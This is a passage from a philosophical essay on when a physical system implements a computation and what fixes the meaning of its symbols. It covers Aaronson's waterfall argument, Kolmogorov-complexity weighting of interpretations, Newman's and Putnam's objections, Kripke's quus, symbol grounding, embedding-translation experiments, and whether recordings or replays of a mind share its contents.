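A reading can also be contorted because of the work needed to apply it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes this point about a waterfall. If the laws of physics are reversible, each of the waterfall's initial states leads to a different final state. If we number n of the initial states from 1 to n, then for any way of shuffling those numbers, we can label the final states so that the waterfall appears to carry out the shuffle. The shuffle might represent the choice of good moves in chess.

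Aaronson suggests trying to play chess with the waterfall. We would need an algorithm that turns a position on the board into an initial state of the water and reads a good move from the final state. He thinks any such algorithm would almost certainly have to work out the move itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, and this doesn't depend on who is looking at it. A chess computer is different, because we can easily translate between the board and the computer's voltages, and that translation alone would not play chess.

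He anticipates the complaint that he has assumed a "reasonable" way to encode the water's states as bits, which could exclude the chess reading from the start. He replies that every computational problem assumes an encoding. Factoring large numbers is thought to be hard, but it would be trivial if the numbers always arrived as lists of their prime factors. If we demanded an encoding of the waterfall that already contained good chess moves, the problem would no longer be only about waterfalls.

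Computer scientists had met a similar difficulty in identifying the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows as a polynomial of the input's size. If a problem counted as one of the hardest whenever a polynomial-time algorithm could use its solution to solve every other problem in P, then every problem in P would count, because the algorithm can solve the others without help. Researchers therefore restrict the algorithm, for example to a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. Aaronson concludes that it is empty to claim a waterfall and a chess program are equivalent unless we can translate between them by a method too weak to solve either problem.

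This test and description length can give different results. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play is short, but Aaronson estimates that it would need around 10⁶⁰ steps. A rule for reading chess moves off the waterfall could include this program and still be fairly short, and only its running time would show that the rule was doing all the computation. A complete table of good moves would be quick to consult but far too long to store. It therefore seems best to require that the rule be both short and easy to compute. Aaronson's test also concerns how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, so it is less informative about a single run of a fixed length.

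Manheim uses Aaronson's idea to argue against the claim that a rock implements any computation. He points out that a list of consecutive integers "implements" any Turing machine by the same logic, because we can pair the number N with the machine's Nth step. The integers do none of the computing, and somebody has to run the machine elsewhere to write the list of pairs. But Manheim adds that if the mapping is simple compared with the machine, the system we are mapping from must be doing some of the computing.

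He also argues that mapping arbitrary machines to integers would require solving the halting problem, which means determining in general whether a program ever stops. This argument is much weaker, because we can pair a million integers with a program's first million steps just by running it for a million steps.

One reader objected that a mapping is inert, since popcorn in a pan behaves the same whether or not anyone writes the mapping down. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, the popcorn should be conscious with the mapping "left as an exercise for the reader", just as a brain doesn't need anyone to map it. Manheim replied that the computation took place in the mapping, and that it doesn't matter if this happened earlier. The objection is a good one, because a mapping in the mathematical sense exists even if nobody computes it. But it doesn't strengthen the case for conscious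 popcorn if we measure the mapping's length, because a mapping of 8,000 bits is just as long if nobody writes it down.

Another reader thought Manheim had made progress on a hard problem but hadn't refuted the thought experiments, since he still had no general way to determine what a system computes. Manheim agreed that "refuting" might be too strong for the broader claim, but he still thought he had refuted the narrower claim that a wall or a bag of popcorn performs any computation we like. He compared this to recognising that something isn't burning, which he said he could do without a definition of fire.

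### Weighting the readings

We could give every reading a weight instead of accepting some and rejecting others. In the essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik proposes that a reading whose rule has Kolmogorov complexity K should get a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each additional bit halves the weight. With the figures above, the 1,000-step table for the rock gets 1/2⁷⁹⁷⁰ of the weight of the threshold rule for the chip. Tomasik intends these weights for moral judgements, but they also make sense as a measure of how far a system carries out a program.

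Tomasik credits the general approach to Paul Almond, who would apply short "detection" programs to a physical system and see which algorithms they find. Almond observes that if one short program finds an algorithm, many others should find it too, whereas an algorithm that only a very long program can find will turn up rarely. In the most extreme contorted reading in this literature, he says that a complicated enough rule would let us read any algorithm into a single electron. Tomasik hesitates over this because we normally require each state of the computation to have its own physical state, and the electron would have to stand for all of them at once.

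Almond's remark suggests counting all the rules that lead to a result, not only the shortest. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* makes a similar case about programs in general, arguing that something can also be simple because it has very many codes. For example, 1,024 different 30-bit rules that all lead to the same reading together have the weight of a single 20-bit rule. But for a fixed language and a finite output, a theorem by Leonid Levin limits the difference between the two ways of counting to a constant number of bits, so the choice matters little for long runs.

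Tomasik calls readings with a very low weight "joke interpretations", a phrase from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. He shows that even loosely defined processes allow them. On a loose definition, a system shows reinforcement if it keeps doing something and does it more and more. A falling ball meets this definition because it keeps falling and falls faster, and that reading isn't a joke. If the ball hits the ground after five seconds and stays there, we need a joke interpretation to insist that it still shows reinforcement. We can define what it keeps doing as "falling before five seconds or lying on the ground afterwards", and doing it more as having spent more time on the ground. The "or" groups different states together, as it does in Putnam's "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇".

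Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, puts description length into a ratio. His intelligence density is

log N / C,

where C is the number of bits needed to describe a system and N is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help us to describe the other more briefly. By his estimate, a multiplication table for single digits takes about 700 bits. Another 100 bits of rules for carrying digits turn it into a method for multiplying numbers of any length. As the numbers get longer, N grows without limit while C stays at 800, so the density grows too. A plain lookup table needs more bits for every new product, and its density falls towards zero. Choi says that the method knows multiplication and the table has only memorised it.

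Choi thinks the demand for independent outputs also defeats Putnam's argument. We can relabel a wall's conditions however we like, but if each condition determines the next, the later ones contain nothing new. This can't be the whole answer, because the successive steps of a correct multiplication are just as predictable from one another. Choi shows this too, which is why he tests for independence across different inputs. But a wall also responds to different taps, and the detailed motions of its molecules may well be hard to predict from one another. Choi admits that a truly random source would pass his test.

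The other half of Choi's ratio deals with the wall more convincingly. We need a label for each of the wall's responses to turn it into a correct product. Choi says that a system includes everything that contributes to its output, so the labels count towards C, and the wall with its labels is another lookup table.

### How far to trust the measure

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another if we add a translator, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the longer translator. If that translator is 1,000 bits long, an 8,000-bit table will still be longer than a 30-bit threshold after a change of language. But 1,000 bits is far more than the 24-bit table for three steps, so two people who use different languages could rank the readings of a very short run in opposite orders.

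The same goes for the four-bit adder. Any of its 21 trillion labellings takes at most 45 bits to specify, too few for us to say much about which labellings are plain. If the adder worked on 32-bit numbers, an arbitrary labelling would take about 131 billion bits, and the choice of language would hardly matter.

Somebody could still design a language after seeing the rock, with a one-bit command that stands for the whole table, but the definition of the language would then contain the 8,000 bits. The limit of 2ᴸ short rules also holds in every language, so we can choose which readings are short, but only a tiny fraction of them can be.

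This partly answers Chalmers, who doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states. Description length lets us rank rules on a scale without drawing such a line. A uniform threshold is so much shorter to describe than a table of 8,000 bits that no sensible choice of language could reverse their order, but the measure can't settle whether a 60-bit rule is more natural than a 70-bit one. We also can't use it to choose between the two thresholds of Shagrir's gate, since 2.5 volts and 5 volts take about the same number of bits to state.

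A short rule isn't always the right one either. Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that simplicity is a property of a model's form, while success in new cases is a property of its function, so when a system interacts with its surroundings, any connection between simplicity and success depends on interpretation. We still have to test a reading by its predictions, as Geiger and colleagues do, because a short rule may predict badly.

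Real computers are also a problem for the view that the correct rule is very short. Sprevak pointed out that they move data around in memory, but the rule needn't get longer with each move, because it can use the machine's record of where everything is. A machine that works on encrypted data is a harder case, because the rule must then include a key that we may be unable to find.

More awkwardly, the weight 2⁻ᴷ favours short runs and trivial computations, as Tomasik points out. Over three steps, the table for the rock gets 64 times the weight of the threshold rule for the chip. A machine that only moves from one state to another gets even more weight. We can find one in any physical process, even the whole universe, with a short and reliable reading that counts everything before noon as the first state and everything after noon as the second.

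Tomasik considers giving trivial computations so little value that their high weights don't matter. Another option is the ratio that Manheim's reader proposed, which compares the length of the rule with the length of the run's own description. A three-step run takes at most about 24 bits to describe without the rock, so by this measure a 24-bit table doesn't count as finding the run in the rock. But with numbers this small, the choice of description language can change the ratio a lot.

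The ratio would also give an exact record of a chip's voltages during a run the same score as the chip, since the same threshold rule works on both. Description length measures how plainly a run is present in a physical record, and a counterfactual condition like Millhouse's is needed to distinguish the machine from the record.

Tomasik tries to avoid favouring trivial computations by borrowing from the way scientists choose between theories. We imagine that some computation c, under some interpretation i, produced the physical system p that we observe. By Bayes' theorem,

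P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i).

The last factor is the prior probability, which is high for simple computations with simple interpretations. The factor before it is high if the computation predicts the physical details well. A two-state automaton has a high prior but predicts almost none of those details, so we might hope the product would favour a computation in between, such as the program that the chip is running.

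Over a long run, a complete physical theory of the chip beats the program. Suppose the program leaves 100 bits of detail about the exact voltages unexplained at each step, while the physical theory, including the chip's starting condition, takes 10,000 more bits to state but predicts every detail. The program loses a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ to the physical theory at each step, so the two are level after 100 steps, and the physical theory's lead grows from then on. Tomasik recognises that, under his formula, the laws of physics would end up as the computation that every system performs. That answer is defensible, but functionalists wanted a description of the chip, or the brain, that leaves out most of the physics. To get one, we must first decide which details the computation has to explain. Choi makes this choice openly when he treats a brain described by its synapses and the same brain described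 by its molecules as two different systems.

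## Does structure alone fix what symbols are about?

Even if we know which program a machine runs, and so how each of its symbols leads to others, we may not know what the symbols refer to. A symbol in a robot's program might stand for a price, a temperature or a collision, and philosophers disagree about whether we could tell which from a full account of how the program works.

### Newman's objection

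Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. On this view, our knowledge of it is roughly what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if Russell were right, we would know almost nothing about that world. Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are.

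Suppose Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cara, Cara knows Dev, and Dev knows Ann, while the other two pairs are strangers. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, we get a ring. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots don't resemble people and being joined by a line doesn't resemble knowing someone.

Suppose all we know about four objects is that some relation arranges them in a ring. They could be a spoon, the Moon, the Eiffel Tower and an oyster. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so we can define one that holds only between the spoon and the Moon, the Moon and the tower, the tower and the oyster, and the oyster and the spoon. We could do the same with any four objects, so we have learned only that there are four of them. Newman concludes that any collection of things can have any structure that its number of members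 allows.

The same argument applies to a database with four entries and links labelled "knows". If the links only have to match some relation among some objects, they could be about the spoon and the oyster. Something other than the arrangement of the links has to make "knows" stand for acquaintance.

Newman considered the reply that only "real" relations count, not ones we make up by listing pairs. He thought this couldn't help Russell, because someone who knows only which things a relation connects can't tell whether it is real.

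The objection is weaker if some of the words already have meanings. Philosophers of science often restate a theory as a Ramsey sentence, which replaces words such as "electron" with "there is something that…" but keeps the words for things we can observe. Such a sentence still requires the theory to fit the observations, and adds to that only a claim about how many things there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) therefore calls it a confusion to think Newman showed that the sentence amounts only to the claim about number. A program with sensors may be in a similar position, because its connections to the world at least restrict what its inner symbols can be about.

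*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two senses of knowing a structure. The first is knowing only that some relations with the right pattern exist, which is trivial. The second is knowing the pattern of the relations that actually hold between the objects, without knowing which objects they are. This second kind of knowledge is far from trivial, but we can have it only if something has already picked out the relations. This may be why critics often complain, as Smithson (2017) reports in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of the view they defend.

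### Swapping what the words refer to

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language. Imagine a world with only three objects: a cat called Tibbles, a dog called Rex, and a mat called Mat. The cat is on the mat, the dog chases the cat, and only the two animals are furry. We can shift every name to the next object in the list and adjust the meanings of the other words to match.

| Word | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
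| --- | --- | --- |
| "Tibbles" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the mat |
| "Mat" | the mat | the cat |
| "is furry" | the cat and the dog | the dog and the mat |
| "is on" | the cat to the mat | the dog to the cat |
| "chases" | the dog to the cat | the mat to the dog |

On the usual reading, "Tibbles is on Mat" is true because the cat is on the mat. On the shifted reading, the sentence is about the dog and the cat, and it is true because we have assigned "is on" to that pair. "Mat is furry" is false on both readings. Every other sentence we can build from these words, including "something furry chases something", also has the same truth value on both readings.

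Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, so at least six assignments of reference make the same sentences true. For n objects, the number of rearrangements is n factorial. J.R.G. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, notes that philosophers have extended the argument to languages that can express what is possible or necessary. So we can't avoid the problem just by adding sentences about what would have happened, although similar additions ruled out many state mappings for the rock.

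*The Price of Inscrutability* separates the formal result from a disputed premise. We can settle by proof whether many assignments give whole sentences the right values. To conclude that nothing settles what the words refer to, we also have to assume that only facts about whole sentences constrain reference. Putnam, David Lewis, Donald Davidson and W. V. Quine accepted some version of this assumption.

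A natural objection is that "Tibbles" refers to the cat because the cat, and not the dog, caused people to start using the name. Putnam replied that this merely adds more theory, since "causes" is another word whose reference we can shift along with the rest. But the objection is that causation itself connects the word to the cat, however anyone interprets the sentence that reports it. J.R.G. Williams agrees with many others that the permutation argument fails against causal theories of reference. It still shows that we need something besides the pattern of true sentences to determine what words refer to.

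### Quus and the dictionary

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a related problem in which the numerals keep their usual meanings. Kripke defines a function called quus. If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y, and otherwise it is 5. Someone who has only added numbers less than 57 has given answers that fit both plus and quus. If we ask her for 68 + 57, she will say 125, but her past answers don't show that she meant plus all along.

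We can adapt Kripke's example to a calculator that accepts numbers of up to eight digits. If we replace 57 in his definition of quus with 100 million, quus differs from plus only for numbers the calculator can't accept. The calculator's whole transition table, including the runs that never happen, then fits both functions.

Simplicity can help us decide which of two hypotheses to believe, so it would be reasonable to choose plus because it has the shorter definition. But Kripke thought this didn't answer his question, which was what fact would make one of the hypotheses true. Someone could answer that what a machine computes just is the simplest function that fits its behavior.

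That answer works less well when the machine makes mistakes. Suppose a worn cog makes an adding machine give 11 for 7 + 5. The function that exactly fits its behavior includes this result, so by that standard the machine has made no mistake. The four-bit adder discussed earlier gives 0 for 15 + 1, which is an error if the device keeps a shop's accounts but correct if it tells the time on a sixteen-hour clock. We need to know what the machine is supposed to do before we can call a result wrong.

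Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagines somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each string of unfamiliar marks she looks up leads only to more unfamiliar marks. Harnad thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. He proposes connecting some basic symbols to an ability to pick out things through the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn "zebra" from the description "a striped horse".

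People have deciphered ancient scripts using little except the texts. Harnad answers that they already knew a language and a good deal about the world. That is fair, but their success also suggests that a body of text contains a lot of information about its subject, at least for a reader who already knows what people tend to write about.

### Stoica's ambiguous computer

Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, claims that a computer can't think of a number unambiguously, and that human minds don't have this ambiguity. He begins with a gate that has two inputs and one output, each with two physical states. If we choose the labels for each wire separately, we can assign true and false in eight ways, each giving a different logical function. We got only two functions for the AND/OR gate because we used the same labels on every wire.

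He then proves a more general result. Suppose a program keeps its input in memory while it runs, and the computer has a clock that never returns to an earlier state. An n-bit input then gives 2ⁿ possible runs, no two of which share a state. We can therefore relabel every state in the run for one input as the matching state in the run for another. Every transition remains correct, including those in runs that don't take place. For any two inputs, at least (2ⁿ − 2)! such relabellings swap them. For a three-bit input, that is at least 720.

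Stoica illustrates this with a program that checks whether two friends have divided some coins fairly. They have three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, worth 60 cents in total. The program checks only the case in which one friend gets all the coins, and finds a difference of 60 cents. Stoica then converts this into the result for any other division. If the other friend receives a 5-cent coin and the 25-cent coin, the conversion subtracts twice 30 from 60 to get 0, so the division is fair. He concludes that the program checked all 64 divisions at once in encrypted form.

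But the conversion uses the values of the coins and does the arithmetic for the new division. Stoica's general formula for the conversion reverses the run, swaps the input and runs the program forward again. He replies that we can apply these steps as a single transformation. The conversion would still be doing the work, though, and he concedes that getting all 2ⁿ results would take time proportional to 2ⁿ. Aaronson's objection to the chess-playing waterfall applies here too. The conversion may have a short description, since "undo, swap, redo" adds little to the length of the program, but somebody still has to do the second computation to read off its result.

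Stoica argues that minds are different because a reader who examines her own beliefs will find them fairly consistent. If her mind were a computation, he says, her brain would also run all the reinterpreted minds, and nearly all of these would be full of contradictions or noise. He therefore takes the probability that she would find her beliefs consistent to be almost zero if her mind is a computation, and 1 if it is not. Given these probabilities, a reader who started out thinking the two equally likely should become nearly certain that her mind is not a computation.

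This depends on treating all the reinterpreted minds as equally likely. Stoica says they must be, because the relabellings leave the pattern of transitions between the brain's total states unchanged. But they generally don't preserve how individual neurons affect one another. If the parts of a system matter, as Chalmers requires, most of the reinterpreted minds don't exist. If we give more weight to readings whose rules are shorter and easier to compute, the contradictory minds get almost none.

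Stoica rejects any condition on the parts because a universal computer can simulate machines that are built quite differently, which he says would be impossible if structure mattered. That doesn't follow, because a computer that simulates a machine with a larger alphabet can use a block of several cells for each of the machine's symbols, so the simulated parts still correspond to separate groups of real ones. He also admits that a simulated person who followed his argument would wrongly conclude that she wasn't a computation. His argument therefore gives us little reason to think that minds and computers differ in this respect. It also doesn't explain what makes a human thought be about the number seven.

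### Better candidates and richer patterns

The shifted reading of "is furry" applies to the dog and the mat but not to the cat. Lewis thought such a collection was a poor candidate for a word's meaning, however well it fits the sentences people accept. On his view, some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really resemble one another. If two assignments of reference fit our use of language equally well, he thought, the one with the more natural properties is correct. Philosophers call this approach reference magnetism.

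J.R.G. Williams argues that this isn't an arbitrary addition. If words mean whatever the best theory of their use implies, and the best theory is partly chosen for its simplicity, then we need a way to measure simplicity. Lewis measured it by how briefly we can state the theory in terms of perfectly natural properties. Description length would then no longer depend on a choice of language, because the perfectly natural properties would fix the basic vocabulary. But we would have to accept that some properties really are more natural than others. *Lewis on magnetism* doubts that Lewis saw Putnam's problem as a challenge to his own account of meaning, so the proposal may be less central to his work than people often suppose.

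The proposal can also favour the wrong reading. J.R.G. Williams argues that if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough, Lewis's test may give our words definite but wrong referents. For example, if defining "cat" in terms of fundamental physics took an enormously long definition, some simple mathematical pattern that also made our sentences about cats true might have a shorter one.

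Still, restricting the relations makes a large difference. In the world with three objects, suppose "is on" has to stand for being on something. The cat is on the mat, and nothing else is on anything, so "Tibbles" must refer to the cat and "Mat" to the mat. That leaves the dog for "Rex", so fixing one relation eliminates five of the six assignments.

A larger vocabulary makes it easier to rule out wrong matches between names and objects. Suppose a language has a thousand names and one relation that holds between some pairs of the things named. We can match the names to a thousand objects in 1000! ways, so specifying one match takes about 8,530 bits. But there are 499,500 pairs, and each gives us a yes-or-no fact to check. Even if regularities made nine tenths of these facts redundant, we would still have about 50,000 bits for ruling out wrong matches. Cryptographers rule out wrong keys in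 the same way. This is the best argument that a rich enough pattern fits only one subject matter, but it works only if we can't redefine the relation for each match.

Conceptual-role theories can provide some of the fixed relations. On these theories, a symbol's meaning comes from its role in a person's or system's reasoning. For example, a symbol means "and" if the system infers both "A" and "B" from "A and B", and infers "A and B" from "A" and "B" together. It is hard to see what else such a symbol could mean.

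The approach is less convincing for "water". Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, "water" had the same role in people's reasoning on both, but it referred to XYZ there and H₂O here. However rich the pattern of symbols is, it fits both liquids, because they match in every respect the speakers could detect. A defender of conceptual roles can include perception and action in the role, so that the liquid people actually drink counts. This would solve the problem, but the account would no longer rely on the pattern of symbols alone.

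In mathematics, even a complete pattern of symbols can leave open what a symbol refers to. The equation x² = −1 has two solutions, i and −i. If we swap them throughout the theory of complex numbers, every true equation remains true, so we can't determine from their structural role which of them we call i.

### Matching two models without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues tested how much we can learn from the internal pattern of a set of symbols. They worked with embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a list of numbers, usually 768 in this study. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. But different models use incompatible coordinates, so their lists can't be compared directly.

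For each pair of models, they took a million short passages for the first model and a million different passages for the second. All the passages came from a collection of search questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia. Their program, vec2vec, received only the two sets of numbers, and nothing told it which number lists had similar meanings. It learned to translate between the two sets under these requirements:

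- The translated lists should be statistically indistinguishable from real lists in the other set.
- Translating a list into the other model's coordinates and back should return the original.
- Lists that were close together before translation should remain close together.

To test the result, they translated one model's list for a new text and checked whether the other model's list for that text was the nearest of 8,192 candidates, or 800 for tweets. The table gives the share of correct matches for pairs of models built on different underlying networks.

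| Texts or models tested | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia questions and answers | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Tweets | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Medical records | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Translation to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0.00 | 0.72 |

Guessing on the Wikipedia test would be right about once in 8,000 tries, so even the worst result there is far better than chance. Jha and colleagues also tested models that shared an underlying network, but those results provide little evidence. The models' lists were already so similar that comparing them without translation gave at least 99 percent correct matches on the Wikipedia test.

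The method was fragile. With 50,000 lists from one of the models, accuracy for that pair was 81 percent, but with only 10,000 it fell to 1 percent. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. Removing any one of the main training requirements reduced accuracy to zero for the pair they tested.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) repeated the main experiment with a simpler method that comes closer to the philosophers' question. The method sorts each model's lists into clusters and measures how similar that model's clusters are to each other. It then looks for the pairing of clusters across the two models that best matches their tables of similarities. These pairs provide a rough translation, which the method improves by repeatedly matching nearby lists. The final translation is linear, so it can do little more than rotate one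 space onto the other. Dar reports accuracy as good as the original's or better, using 60,000 samples on an ordinary processor. The matching step often needs several attempts, so the method repeats it and combines the results.

This is good evidence that a rich pattern can have essentially one good match. The translation rule is simple and works on texts that weren't used to find it, so it isn't a contorted reading. But the experiments match one set of symbols to another, not to the world. If Harnad's learner had a second dictionary, in Korean, she might work out which Chinese words match which Korean ones and still not know what any of them meant. Jha and colleagues could extract information from the translated lists, such as the topics of private emails, because they already understood one of the two models.

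Matching a language model to a vision model would be a more demanding test, because images come from the things that words describe. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the two kinds of model become more alike as they improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that their agreement drops as the comparison includes more data, and remains below the agreement between models of the same kind. More detailed captions helped only up to a point. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues also found a substantial gap in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that agreement levels off among recent language models, but Herbst and colleagues find that it still rises as models become more capable if the captions are clean and informative.

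*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a theorem for one family of training methods. Two separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data come from one world and their training treats the same states of that world as related. The theorem assumes that the models share a subject matter, so it can't explain what makes their symbols about it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that meaning has the same structure across languages, images and sounds, but presents this as a hypothesis. Even if it is true, having the same structure as something isn't enough to represent it, since two copies of a map have the same structure without either being a map of the other.

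### Causes, functions and use

Most theories of content therefore add something to structure. The simplest addition is a causal condition that a symbol stands for whatever regularly causes it. This rules out the spoon and the oyster in the database example, and it explains why people on Putnam's other planet refer to XYZ.

Jerry Fodor emphasised that a simple causal theory has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose horses cause a certain symbol in an animal's brain, but so do cows on dark nights. If the symbol stands for whatever causes it, it stands for both horses and cows on dark nights, so the animal is never wrong. Fodor tried to solve this by saying that cows cause the symbol only because horses do, and not the other way round.

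Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, hold that a symbol's content depends on the function of the systems that produce or use it, which is what evolution selected those systems to do. A heart that fails to pump blood is still supposed to pump it, and a symbol may still be supposed to indicate horses even when a cow triggers it by mistake. The function can come from learning instead of evolution, if an animal or a machine keeps a symbol because it led to good results.

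A signal's function doesn't always settle what it represents either. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and in its usual surroundings most of these are insects it can eat. The signal in its brain could stand for food, for flies or for small dark moving things, because selection favoured frogs that caught things that were all three. Millikan and Neander disagree about which it stands for. Like the mechanistic account discussed earlier, a theory based on function doesn't apply to a creature that came together by chance.

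We can also look at how a system uses a symbol. If a frog's signal leads it to swallow something, and swallowing helps only when the thing is food, that supports reading the signal as "food". Geiger and colleagues connect a symbol's content to both its causes and its effects. They add that the algorithm a system runs helps determine which of its parts we should treat as symbols. So very permissive mapping rules give us too many claims about content as well as too many programs.

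### What do an agent's rewards stand for?

The learning agent discussed earlier repeats an act after the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, and drops it after 1111, 1011 and 1000. This behavior is easier to explain if we read the rewards as signed numbers. The essay on Reducing Suffering compares this inference with theories in which content depends on function, because we work out what the symbols represent from how the system uses them.

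Six rewards give us little evidence for choosing between the readings, because the unsigned reading also yields a short rule: the agent repeats acts with rewards below 8 and drops the others. We could learn more by offering it choices. Suppose it prefers 0111 to 0011, 0000 to 1111, and 1111 to 1000. On the signed reading, it prefers 7 to 3, 0 to −1 and −1 to −8, so it always chooses the larger number. On the unsigned reading, it prefers 7 to 3 and 15 to 8, but 0 to 15. The shortest way to describe these preferences is to subtract 16 from any number above 7, which gives its signed value, and say that the agent prefers more to less. The unsigned reading then works only because it includes the signed one.

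We can infer from these choices that 1011 acts as −5, but not what it is −5 of, even if we leave aside whether someone could reverse good and bad throughout the system. The same program could control a robot whose bumper produces negative rewards when it hits something, or play a game in which it loses coins.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation. She wrote them for language models, but they also apply to the robot. A part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property.

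The reward register carries information about collisions if its contents depend on whether the robot has hit something. We can check by recording the register over many runs and testing whether its contents predict collisions. If the register contains 1011 equally often in empty corridors and crowded ones, it fails this criterion.

Information isn't enough, because the robot might also copy each reward into a log that nothing in its program reads. A technician can learn about collisions from the log, but the robot doesn't use it. We can test whether the robot uses the register by writing 1011 into it when the robot has hit nothing. If the robot then avoids the act that preceded the change, its later behavior depends on the register. If we change the log instead, the robot behaves as before.

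Suppose next that the bumper jams and produces 1011 in an empty corridor, and the robot stops going there. The register seems to have misrepresented a collision, even though the program responds to 1011 exactly as its transition table requires. The register is wrong only because its function is to indicate collisions. It has that function because designers put it there to do this, or because a learning process kept it for helping the robot avoid collisions. In the game, the same marks and transitions would be about coins.

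The criteria don't always single out one content. If the robot brushes against a curtain, the bumper detects pressure even though the curtain can't damage the robot. The register's value is then wrong if it stands for harmful collisions, but correct if it stands for pressure on the bumper. If the robot never touched a curtain while learning, and its designers never thought about one, its history may not determine which of the two the register stands for.

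## Does a recording of a mind have the contents of that mind?

An engineer could log every state that the robot's program goes through in an afternoon, including the 1011 in the reward register when the bumper touched the curtain. With far better instruments than anyone has now, a neuroscientist could log a person's brain while she had a toothache. The log would contain the same sequence of states as her brain did, but few people would say that the log has a toothache. Schweizer counts a typed list of configurations as a run of a Turing machine. Anyone who agrees with him needs some reason other than its being a list to deny that the log is a run of her mind.

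### Four ways to repeat a run

Suppose a needle pricks a woman's finger. Neuron A fires and makes B fire, B makes C fire, and C makes her pull her hand away. If somebody had told her to keep still, neuron D would have fired and stopped C, but nobody did, so D didn't fire. We could preserve or repeat this event in at least four ways.

A static record lists neural firings on paper or on a disk. The list may be complete, but no entry produces another. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, mention a similar case, an algorithm laid out along a wall. The wall preserves the order of the steps only in space, which they think makes it importantly different from a computer running the algorithm.

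A replay puts the neurons, or stand-ins for them, through the recorded states. The tape makes neuron A fire, then B, then C, but none of these firings causes the next. Likewise, no frame of an ordinary film causes the next frame.

A re-run executes a program again on the saved inputs from its first run. If the program simulates the four neurons, its state for A produces its state for B, as it did the first time. If the program uses random numbers, the saved file has to include those too, or the states may differ from those in the first run.

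A lookup table stores an answer for every possible series of inputs. The table for the pricked finger needs only four entries. The hand moves if there is a needle and no instruction to keep still, and it doesn't move in the other three cases. Tables grow quickly as exchanges get longer. With ten possible inputs at each turn, a table covering twenty turns needs about 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries.

| | What produces each state? | If someone had silenced B | If there had been an instruction to keep still |
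| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static record | Nothing, since the entries are already there | The entry for C stays the same | The entry for C stays the same |
| Replay | The tape | C fires anyway | C fires anyway |
| Re-run | The state before it and the saved inputs | C stays silent | C stays silent |
| Lookup table | The inputs so far, which select an answer | There is no B to silence | The hand stays still |

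The re-run has every causal link and every counterfactual of the first run. A computationalist, who holds that the right computation is enough for a mind, therefore has no reason to treat the two runs differently, and should accept that the second included a toothache if the first did.

In 1981, Ned Block described a lookup table that gives the right answer to every input without going through any of the steps. Chalmers worried that such a table, like his own device with an input memory, might implement every simple finite-state automaton with the same behavior. A finite table eventually runs out, but human lives are finite too, and it troubled him that even an infinite table might be as conscious as we are. His automata with separate parts avoid this result, because a table doesn't have parts that act on one another the way neurons do.

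The philosopher Arnold Zuboff took the idea of a replay to an extreme in "The Story of a Brain", which Maudlin (1989) summarizes in *Computation and Consciousness*. Scientists stretch and then cut the connections between a brain's neurons, and fit each neuron with an "impulse cartridge" that stimulates it exactly when its neighbours would have. Finally, they scatter the neurons across the universe. Every neuron still fires at the right time, but it is hard to believe that together they still have an experience. Zuboff used the story to attack the idea that the state of a person's nervous system determines what she experiences.

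Maudlin replies that a computationalist doesn't have to accept that the scattered neurons preserve the pattern. In the original brain, B would not have fired if A had not. With the cartridges, B fires whatever A does, so the neurons no longer run the same program. Maudlin adds that a pattern of neural activity depends on the roles neurons play, not on which individual cells fire. If we exchanged two neurons in someone's brain, the pattern would survive only if each took over the other's role, and the scattered neurons have no roles.

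This is a good answer to Zuboff, and it works for static records too. But it makes the person's experience depend partly on what her neurons would have done in other circumstances.

### Does it matter what would have happened?

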